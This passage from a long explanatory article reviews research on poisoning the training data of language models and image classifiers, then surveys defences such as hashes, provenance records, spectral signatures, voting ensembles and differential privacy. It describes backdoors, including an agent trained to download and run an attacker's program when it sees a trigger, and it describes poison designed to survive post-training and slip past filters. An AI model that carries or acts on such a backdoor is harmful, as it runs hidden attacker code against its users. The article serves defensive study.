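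In one test, however, Souly and colleagues needed about 4,100 poisoned examples, not 250. They trained the model on batches of 1,024 examples that contained only poison, and the attack took about four batches to work well. Packing the examples together probably wasted many of them. A batch produces only one gradient step however much poison it contains, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. They repeated this test from three points in Pythia's training, one almost at the end, and the amount of clean text the model had already trained on made no difference.

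When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate gradually fell. In one case it fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which made the attack last longest.

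Right after poisoning, a model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked in many cases, so the backdoor became harder to discover by accident.

Training that directly opposed the behaviour was much more effective. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. They had planted the same backdoor in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, and 100 such examples brought the success rate there below 30%.

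A developer doesn't normally know which behaviour to train against, so this test was unusually favourable to the defender. The test may still help explain Zhang and colleagues' results. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a jailbreak, but it doesn't cover what to do when a strange phrase is followed by gibberish.

### Making an agent run a command

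An attacker could do more harm with a backdoor in an *agent*, a language model that can act on a computer as well as write text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent run a command that downloads and executes a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time without changing the model again.

The researchers trained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. They then trained the models to use a command line, using only clean data. This post-training consisted of fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

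They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of a certain company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to do anything once the agent was in use. This second trigger worked just as well with paths that had not appeared in the poisoned data.

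The table shows success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues let the agent try each task 32 times and mainly reported the share of tasks on which it ran the command at least once. They reasoned that a widely used agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

| Parameters | Natural trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
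|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's summary reports 92.7%, but the success rate for a single try was about half. The gap is proportionally larger for the rare string. If every task had had a 1.8% chance of success on each try, about 44% would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so the model must have been much more susceptible on some tasks than on others.

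The results also varied a lot between runs. With the natural trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ran the command at least once on 24% of tasks in one run and 84% in another. The type of task also differed between the two triggers. The tests of the natural trigger were requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a plausible answer, whereas Hu and colleagues tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and excluded anything that involved downloading or installing. Clean models never produced the command in either test, so the poison was certainly responsible, but the type of task may account for part of the difference between the triggers.

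Most of the backdoors were barely detectable after pretraining, because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive tasks. Fine-tuning on clean data taught them the format, which made the backdoors usable. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the natural trigger's success rate over 32 tries rose from 2.9% to 55.9%, and the later stages changed it little. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, and they produced the command in at most 0.06% of tries without the trigger.

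The form of the poison mattered as much as the trigger. One version consisted of invented dialogues in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, much like those Zhang and colleagues used. The other was ordinary technical prose that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. With the natural trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once on 92.7% of tasks if its training data included the prose, but on only 3.2% if it included the dialogues.

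Hu and colleagues suggest that the dialogues teach a way of responding, which the clean dialogues in post-training overwrite. In their view, the prose teaches something closer to a belief about how certain computers work, which nothing in post-training contradicts and which the model can apply in formats it has never seen. They didn't test this explanation directly. Even if it is wrong, the result is a problem for developers, because technical prose is much harder to filter out than dialogues in a recognisable format.

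The attack weakened sharply with less poison. A rate of 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 poisoned documents. The largest model responded to the rare string at least once on 0.8% of tasks with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 1.4% with 2,500. These are single runs, so the small increase is probably chance.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, in five runs with various sizes and triggers, and the attack never worked. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But 2,500 of them, which contained slightly more text than Souly and colleagues' 250, hardly worked either. It takes much more poison to make an agent run a particular command after post-training than to make a model produce gibberish before it.

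### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many poisoned comments reach a corpus (see the previous section), also trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on such comments. Each comment favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and the attack used no trigger. They tested whether a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so in 51–57% of cases.

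The next table shows how many percentage points the poison added to this figure when 0.1% of tokens were poisoned. The last column is the shift after fine-tuning divided by the shift before it.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
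| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All the models picked up the preference about equally well during pretraining, but clean fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so the difference between the two largest models may well be noise.

The amount of poison made little difference to the shift that remained after fine-tuning. In the largest model, that shift was 2.3 points at a poison rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%.

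In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to make harmful medical statements but scored as well as a clean model on standard medical benchmarks. As with Graf and colleagues' comments, this attack needs no trigger and can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

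### Do larger models retain more poison?

Hu and colleagues found that poison lasts better in larger models, and Graf and colleagues found the opposite. The poison rate does not explain the disagreement, because both used 0.1%. A shortage of poison in Graf and colleagues' larger models does not explain it either. They trained each model on about 40 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest was trained on 20 times as much poison as the smallest and still retained less of it.

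The two studies also measured different things. Hu and colleagues checked whether an agent ran a command at least once in 32 tries, which detects even a slight tendency, while the other study compared the probabilities of two sentences, which averages over many weak preferences. This difference can't explain the opposite trends, because Hu and colleagues' success rate for a single try also rises steeply with size.

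A more likely reason is that one study planted a backdoor and the other a preference. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to change how the model responds to it. But the data contains plenty of questions and answers, and a model that learns from them to give balanced answers may lose a planted bias even if no example mentions Boeing. Larger models may be better at learning this. However, Zhang and colleagues' results count against this explanation, because the preferences they planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and they saw no clear relation with model size.

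The form of the poison may also affect whether it lasts. Graf and colleagues wrote theirs as questions and answers, and Hu and colleagues found that dialogues survive post-training poorly. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the preference disappeared entirely from the largest model after fine-tuning, but the text was still a question followed by an answer. They didn't try prose that states the preference as a fact, which might have lasted longer.

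The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, because the studies cover different model sizes. Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues observed took place below 709 million parameters, and Hu and colleagues' smallest model had 600 million. Planted behaviour might persist less as small models get bigger, then more as models get larger still. Testing this would require planting a backdoor and a preference in the same models, in the same style of writing, and then applying the same post-training, which none of these studies did.

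Earlier studies differ on whether larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Zhang and colleagues list three that found they were and one that found no clear relation. In their own experiments, larger models were more vulnerable to prompt stealing, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with model size.

### Poison in the post-training data

An attacker with access to the post-training data, such as a contractor, needs far fewer examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poison examples they needed.

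They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The backdoor that switches to German reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poison examples, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the smallest set, 50 examples are 5% of the data, and in the largest they are 0.05%. A formula they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

where n is the total number of training examples and k the number of poisoned ones. According to this formula, a training set 100 times as large requires only about five more poison examples for the same success rate. The formula gives lower values of k than the experiments did, and Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data would have produced a different equation, so only the general trend is worth relying on.

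Other details of the training mattered more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers cut the step size to a sixteenth, the attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poison examples instead of 20. Poison worked best when they scattered it throughout the data. When they put it all at the start, enough clean fine-tuning afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 examples and the step size stayed constant, but badly if the step size shrank during training, as it often does in practice.

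Earlier research on instruction data, the sample tasks and answers used in fine-tuning, found similar numbers. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan and colleagues (2023) attacked T5, an older language model from Google. According to Souly and colleagues, 100 poison examples were enough to make the model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative.

*PoisonForge* (2026) reports a broader test of such attacks on 12 models. The attacker tried to make a model insert names, years or places into its answers. On average, the attack succeeded 57.7% of the time when the planted item appeared repeatedly and 26.0% when it appeared once. Longer answers were harder to poison. Some models also generalised from the poison. Ten poison examples that mentioned only seven different years led models to insert 39 different years on average, most of which were not in the poison. A developer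 who searched the training data for those years would therefore not find the cause.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are vulnerable too. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), the attack success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% when 2% of the training data was poisoned. The poisoned models also did better than the original model on standard tests, so a developer who looked only at test scores would have concluded that the new data helped.

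Preference data seems to be harder to poison. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a separate *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a jailbreak by labelling harmful answers as better when the trigger was present. They had to poison about 5% of the comparisons to get the backdoor into the finished chatbot. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers directly here, and the poison has to affect the reward model strongly enough to change the chatbot as well.

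### How far the results apply to real models

The best-known figure, 250 documents, comes from a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. This would be of little use to most attackers, because a user would notice at once and probably try again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues agree that more complicated behaviour may need more poison, and Hu and colleagues' failures with 250 documents suggest that it does. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planted documents to an assistant that has been through realistic post-training.

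The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 short web comments would contain only a few per cent as much poisoned text.

Another objection is that the models were small. In an announcement with the same title as the paper, two of the researchers, Davies and Gal (2025), say that 250 documents can be enough "regardless of model size or training data volume". The experiments support this for models between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Leading models are much larger and are trained on trillions of tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be nearly 40 times as large as the biggest one in the experiments, so the same 250 documents would be much further apart. In the spam filter with weight decay, long stretches of clean data between poison examples did weaken the backdoor. No such weakening was visible up to 260 billion tokens, and I would not be surprised if the number of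 documents needed stayed roughly constant well beyond that, but nobody outside the large companies can easily check.

Researchers also spread the poison at random through the corpus in all the experiments that pretrained models from scratch, which is close to the best case for an attacker. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that concentrates on high-quality data. If an attacker's documents all come from ordinary web pages, the model might train on most of them well before the end. Hu and colleagues say it is unknown how poison fares in such a phase. The slow decay in the Pythia experiments suggests that a short clean phase would weaken a backdoor without removing it.

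There has also been little independent replication. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three main backdoor studies (Zhang et al., Souly et al. and Hu et al.). Few other groups can afford to pretrain dozens of models.

The large AI companies could answer the question of scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers deliberately plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poison rates, and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a run already planned, and it would provide known backdoors for testing detection methods.

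## Can poison be kept out of the training data?

Developers can keep some poison out. They can check that a downloaded file matches the one the publisher saw, and Wikipedia could give its editors time to remove vandalism before it releases a snapshot. Neither measure helps if the poison was there from the start. To find such poison, developers have to screen the data itself, but statistical filters often fail against an attacker who has prepared for them. Poison in a web corpus can also be so rare that nearly everything a filter flags is harmless.

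### Checking that a file has not changed

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number for a file of any size. Changing a single pixel of an image gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the publisher of an image dataset lists each image's hash beside its web address, a developer can download the image, calculate its hash and discard the image if the hash doesn't match the listed one.

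Checking that each image is the original stops split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys an expired domain and replaces the images there. The attacker can still put any image at the address, but a replacement will fail the check.

Hashes help only if datasets list them and download programs check them. When Carlini and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets, both old collections of faces, listed hashes. Neither had an official download program, and only one of the six popular download scripts the researchers examined for each dataset checked the hashes. After the researchers contacted the publishers, those of six datasets, including LAION-400M, adopted SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an optional check to the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But three large datasets released after the first version of their paper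 had no hashes.

The main drawback is that the check also rejects images with harmless changes, and websites often resize or recompress images. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of CC3M with the files at the same addresses in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A developer who required matching hashes would have lost 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available.

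A *perceptual hash*, which stays the same or nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M includes these hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider this a real defence.

A hash also can't show that the file it was calculated from was harmless. If an attacker's image was already at the address when the publisher calculated the hash, that image will pass the check. Publishers who add hashes years after releasing a dataset run this risk unless they have kept the original files.

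Developers also have to trust the publisher's list. Someone who broke into the publisher's systems could change the captions or give different lists to different people. Carlini and colleagues suggest recording every version in a public log so that outsiders can spot a discrepancy. The certificates that identify secure websites are already logged this way.

### Giving editors time to respond

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, because the false edit is already in the official snapshot. The attacker has to know when Wikipedia will copy an article, and Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to make that knowledge less useful.

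Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so an edit made at a random time would be online for only about a tenth of the copying period:

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

By this estimate, random order would protect about 90% of articles, provided the attacker doesn't keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

The other option is to copy the articles, wait a day, and apply any corrections made in the meantime before releasing the snapshot. About half of all reversions happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would reduce the share of vandalism that remains from 50% to 10%. Wikipedia would have to accept only corrections by trusted editors, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete accurate text.

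These percentages cover only vandalism that someone eventually noticed. A plausible false date in an obscure article may stay up for years, and Wikipedias in smaller languages have fewer people to catch such errors. Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness when the researchers reported it.

It is hard to do anything similar for Common Crawl. No editor is responsible for the whole web, there is no trusted original to compare a page with, and a page can change completely for legitimate reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest using an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites. This would hinder a lone attacker, but an operation with as many sites as the Pravda network could post the same pair on enough of its own sites to meet the requirement. A developer who applied the rule to text would also lose everything that appears on only one page.

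### Knowing where the data came from

Developers can also keep a *provenance record*, which shows where each item came from and who has changed it. Such records are central to the advice in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI wrote with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

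The agencies advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible and to record every change to the data in a database whose entries cannot be altered or deleted. The original data should carry a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Whoever revises the data should sign the new version. The advice explicitly covers fine-tuning data and human feedback as well as the original training set.

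Such records are most useful against insiders. If a developer discovers that one contractor has planted a backdoor, the developer can use the record to find everything else that contractor supplied and retrain without it. Without a record, the developer might have to discard the whole dataset.

But a signature shows only who supplied a document and that nobody has changed it since, not that the content is true or harmless. The agencies also recommend asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no *known* compromised material, but this offers little protection against poison nobody has found. Most web pages have no signature, so a developer who accepted only signed text would have very little to train on.

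The European Union's AI Act will make some of this a legal duty. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to manage the quality of their training data and track its origin. Article 15 names data poisoning and requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. Neither article prescribes a particular method.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

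### Testing the effect of each example

If a developer can't tell from an example's source whether it is safe, they can test how training on it affects a model. Nelson and colleagues did this with the spam filter SpamBayes. They trained the filter on a small sample of mail, with and without each email they were testing, and compared its accuracy on other mail. They rejected the email if it made the filter clearly worse. The test caught all the dictionary emails without rejecting ordinary spam.

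The method did not work against the emails designed to block a rival's bid. Those emails target a message that hasn't arrived yet, so they hardly change accuracy on existing mail. The method also misses backdoors, as other accuracy tests do. It needs extra training runs for every example, which is practical for a program that counts words but not for a large neural network.

### Removing outliers

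Outlier removal takes less computation, because it looks for unusual examples without measuring the harm they do. It relies on poison differing from clean data, as poison usually must to change the model.

In the spam filter that counts exclamation marks, two emails with 155 each were enough to raise the average for 100 legitimate emails from 2 to 5. If the developer first removes every supposedly legitimate email with more than 8, the attacker needs 100 emails with 8 each:

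(100 × 2 + 100 × 8) / 200 = 5

The attack is still possible, but it takes 50 times as many emails. A limit of 5 would prevent it but would also discard some legitimate mail.

### Spectral signatures

A picture with a backdoor trigger may differ from a clean one by a single pixel, which is not enough to make it an outlier. But the pixel has a much larger effect on the features of a network that has learned to rely on it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore look for outliers in the network's features instead of the pictures themselves:

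1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the images with one label and record each image's features f from a late layer of the network.
3. Calculate the average f̄ of these features and subtract it from each image's features. This is called centring.
4. Find the direction v in which the centred features vary most. In linear algebra, this is the top singular vector of the matrix that has the centred features as its rows.
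5. Give each image the score ((f − f̄) · v)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poison images the developer thinks there could be.
7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

Suppose a class has eight clean images and two poison images, each with two features. The first feature is +1 for half the images of each kind and −1 for the other half. The second responds to the trigger, so it is 0 for the clean images and 10 for the poison images. The second feature averages 2 and varies much more than the first, so v points along it. The clean images score (0 − 2)² = 4 and the poison images score (10 − 2)² = 64.

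Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a trigger to one class. Before the removal step, the backdoors worked on 74% to nearly 100% of test images with the trigger. One removal step removed all the poison in 20 of the 36 runs they list for their main type of network. After retraining, the attack success rate was at most 8.3%, and never more than 1.5 percentage points above the rate at which a clean network made the same mistake.

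In the worst run, 57 of the 250 poison images remained. The backdoor had also worked least well in this run to begin with, which makes sense because a trigger stands out less when the network has only partly learned it. The remaining images were too few to restore the backdoor, and its success rate still fell from 74% to 2%.

The method discards many clean images too. If the developer expects up to 250 poison images, it removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At least 3,500 of those are clean. On CIFAR-10, removing these images had almost no effect on accuracy.

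Tran and colleagues also prove that the method can separate nearly all the poison from nearly all the clean examples if

distance between the two averages ≥ σ × √(6/ε)

The distance is between the average features of the clean examples and those of the poison. ε is the poison's share of the class, and σ is the largest standard deviation allowed for either group's features in any direction. The averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the class is poison, and about 77σ apart if 0.1% is. The method can work in practice when this condition isn't met, but the formula shows why small amounts of poison are harder to find.

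An attacker can also avoid making the features unusual, for example with a hidden-trigger backdoor, whose poison images don't contain the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the spectral method on 800 images, 100 of which were poison images of this kind. The researchers specified which class to search and set the method to flag up to 135 images. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poison images, whereas flagging 135 at random would have found about 17. For one pair, it found almost half.

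Researchers have since applied the method to models that process computer code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every backdoor attack tested on these models could reach a 100% success rate, even with 1% of the training data poisoned. It also warns that the attacks could lead developers to prefer the poisoned model to a clean one.

### Attacks designed to pass the filters

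The hidden-trigger attack passed the spectral filter even though it wasn't designed to. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied attackers who deliberately choose poison that a filter will accept. They tested general-damage attacks on linear classifiers against five common filters, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class.

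| Filter | What it removes | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Examples far from the average of their class | It stays just inside the limit |
| Slab | Examples far from their class average along the line between the two class averages | It stays just inside the limit |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many similar poison examples make the model fit them |
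| Subspace | Examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data | Many similar poison examples become one of the main patterns |
| Nearest neighbour | Examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | The poison examples are one another's neighbours |

With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24%, whichever filter the developer used. They raised a film-review classifier's error rate from 12% to 29%. The filters stopped earlier attacks, which did not take them into account.

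The last three filters fail because whether they remove an example depends partly on the other examples, some of which the attacker supplies. Koh and colleagues prove that bunching the poison together needn't limit what it can do. For support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, an attacker can achieve the same result with copies of just two different examples, one in each class. The proof assumes that the filter's limits stay fixed and have a simple (convex) shape. Deleting duplicates wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random variation to each copy.

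One of the attacks avoids solving the full two-level problem by working backwards. It first chooses *decoy parameters*, which describe a model that makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the training data fairly well. It then calculates which poison examples would make training end at those parameters. The attacker can require the decoy model to fit the poison well too, so a developer who looks for examples with a high loss won't find the poison.

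The attacker in these experiments had unrealistic advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Some of the poisoned "emails" were lists of word counts that might not correspond to any sensible sentence, which a human reader would notice. The five filters didn't include Tran and colleagues' method, and bunching might make the poison easier for that method to find, since it looks for a group that stands apart in one direction. Even so, these results show that a filter's success against attacks that weren't designed to evade it is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who has prepared for it.

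### Looking for 250 documents on the web

Web text is even harder to screen because it has no labels to divide it into classes and may contain very little poison. In a corpus of 500 million documents, the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a simple backdoor would be one in two million. If the whole corpus were treated as a single class, the average features of the poison and the clean text would have to be about 3,500 standard deviations apart to meet Tran and colleagues' condition.

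Suppose a developer does have a filter that catches 99% of the 250 poisoned documents, or about 248. Its *false-positive rate* is the share of clean documents it flags by mistake.

| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Clean documents per poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000,000 | About 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | About 2,000 |
| 0.001% | 5,000 | About 20 |
| 0.0001% | 500 | About 2 |

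Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes, only about one flagged document in 2,000 would be poisoned. At a minute per flagged document, one reviewer would need more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to check them all. Reviewers might also fail to recognise the poison.

The developer could skip the review and delete everything the filter flags. Losing 0.1% of a web corpus would matter little, since ordinary quality filters remove far more. But the losses might be uneven, because a filter that looks for gibberish could remove a large share of the corpus's chemical formulas or texts in rare languages. Carlini and colleagues quote other researchers' similar warning that filters can erase the experiences of marginalised people.

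The larger problem is that nobody can count on catching 99% of an unknown kind of poison. Gibberish is fairly easy to detect by its high perplexity, but fluent false prose, like what Hu and colleagues planted, looks much like the rest of the web. A developer could search for unusual phrases that recur in a few hundred documents, since the poisoned documents behind a backdoor have to share a trigger. But many harmless phrases, such as product names and legal notices, also recur this way.

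An attacker can also respond to a good filter by planting more poison. If the filter catches a share r of the poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant

250 / (1 − r)

to get 250 through. That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90% and 25,000 if it catches 99%. This assumes that each document has the same independent chance of getting through. An attacker who finds a style of writing that the filter always accepts needs only the original 250.

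Screening is much more practical for post-training data. If 50 of the 10,000 examples in a fine-tuning set are poisoned, the same filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 60 examples, 10 of them clean, and one person could read them all in an afternoon.

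## Can a model be trained to resist poison, or be cleaned afterwards?

Some training methods limit how much harm a few poison examples can do, and for small image classifiers researchers can prove the limit. Nobody has a comparable proof useful for large language models. For those, researchers have tried scanning the finished model for backdoors, and removing them by deleting parts of the network or training it further. These methods often work in published tests, but most tests use simple backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, and none of the methods can prove that a model is clean.

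### Letting many models vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, replace one model with many:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which decides which of k parts the example goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

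An added poison example goes into only one part, so it can affect only the model trained on that part. To ensure that the other models come out exactly as they would have without it, the developer also sorts the examples in each part and fixes the random numbers used in training.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, 170 for "dog" and 80 for "cat". If a poison example makes one model switch from "dog" to "cat", the gap of 90 votes narrows by 2. After 44 such switches "dog" still wins by 126 to 124, so no 44 added examples can change the outcome. A 45th could produce a tie. In general, the number of added examples that a prediction is certain to withstand is

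(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would not. Here that gives 44 or 45.

This makes the method a *certified defence*. The number holds for any poison, even if the attacker knows everything about the system. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part. The photograph is therefore safe from 22 altered examples.

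The proof also helps a developer whose training set may already contain poison. If the attacker added no more than 44 examples, models trained without them would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the poison.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. The last column shows how many training examples an attacker could add or delete with the vote still correct for at least half of the test images.

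| Dataset | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, as the vote is right less than half the time |

With k models, the guarantee can cover at most k/2 examples, so a large guarantee needs many models, each with less data to learn from. The vote mostly corrects the errors of poor models trained on 20 digits each, but it can't do the same for models trained on 50 photographs each.

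The defended classifier is much less accurate on CIFAR-10, at 70% compared with 92% for the undefended classifier in the metagradient experiment. The guarantee also covers only nine images, or 0.018% of the training set. That would be enough against the backdoor that needs a single poison example, but not against feature collision, which used about 50.

Training takes little extra computation, because each model is trained on so few examples. On one graphics processor, the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total and the 1,200 MNIST models took between six and seven hours. Prediction adds more computation, because every prediction requires running all the models.

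The method does much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the pictures without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, and for half of them it withstood 392 false labels in the training data.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger alone would not fool models trained on clean data.

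*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, assigned by a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poison examples in a training set of N. If this is true, splitting the data and voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models need as few examples as possible to learn the task.

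A guarantee against the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment would need at least 500 language models that all agreed. Dividing a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among them would leave each with 20 billion, only enough for a model of about a billion parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Votes are also harder to count for text than for labels such as "dog" or "cat", because 500 language models would rarely write the same sentence. For now, such guarantees are practical only for small classifiers.

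### Limiting the influence of each example

*Differential privacy* is a property of training methods that computer scientists devised to protect the people whose data a model learns from. It requires that adding or removing one example makes little difference to the result. More precisely, if D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one example, then for every possible set of outcomes S,

probability that training on D′ gives an outcome in S ≤ e^ε × probability that training on D does

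A smaller ε means stronger protection. The model then reveals little about any one person's record, and for the same reason a single poison example can't change the model's behaviour much.

The bound weakens quickly as the poison count grows, because m poison examples multiply the probability by up to e^(mε). Suppose ε is 0.1, and a model trained on clean data has a 1% chance of making the error the attacker wants. One poison example can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7%. With 50, the limit is 148%, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. Developers of neural networks often accept an ε of 1 or more, and then five poison examples make the bound useless. For the limit to stay below 100% with 250 poison documents in this example, ε would have to be below about 0.018.

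Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing the gradient step. The training program computes a gradient for each example, shortens any that exceed a fixed length, adds up the gradients in the batch, and adds random noise to the sum. The noise makes the model less accurate, and handling each example's gradient separately takes extra memory and time. Accuracy tends to suffer most on rare kinds of input, because training cannot distinguish a rare but genuine example from a poisoned one. If an attacker has more poison examples than the bound covers, the shortened gradients and noise may still hinder the attack, but the developer has no proof that they will.

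In federated learning, the server can limit a participant's influence by using *robust aggregation* instead of a plain average to combine updates. Suppose four honest participants want to change a parameter by −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and an attacker sends 100. The average is about 20, but the median is 0.1. The server could also discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Such rules fail when attackers make up half the participants, and a smaller group can still shift the model slowly by sending updates within the honest range. These rules can also discard honest updates, such as those from a hospital whose patients are unusual.

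### Searching a finished model for a trigger

A company that downloads a model usually can't see its training data, so it has to look for backdoors in the model itself. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class it looks for a small patch that makes the model assign that class to any picture:

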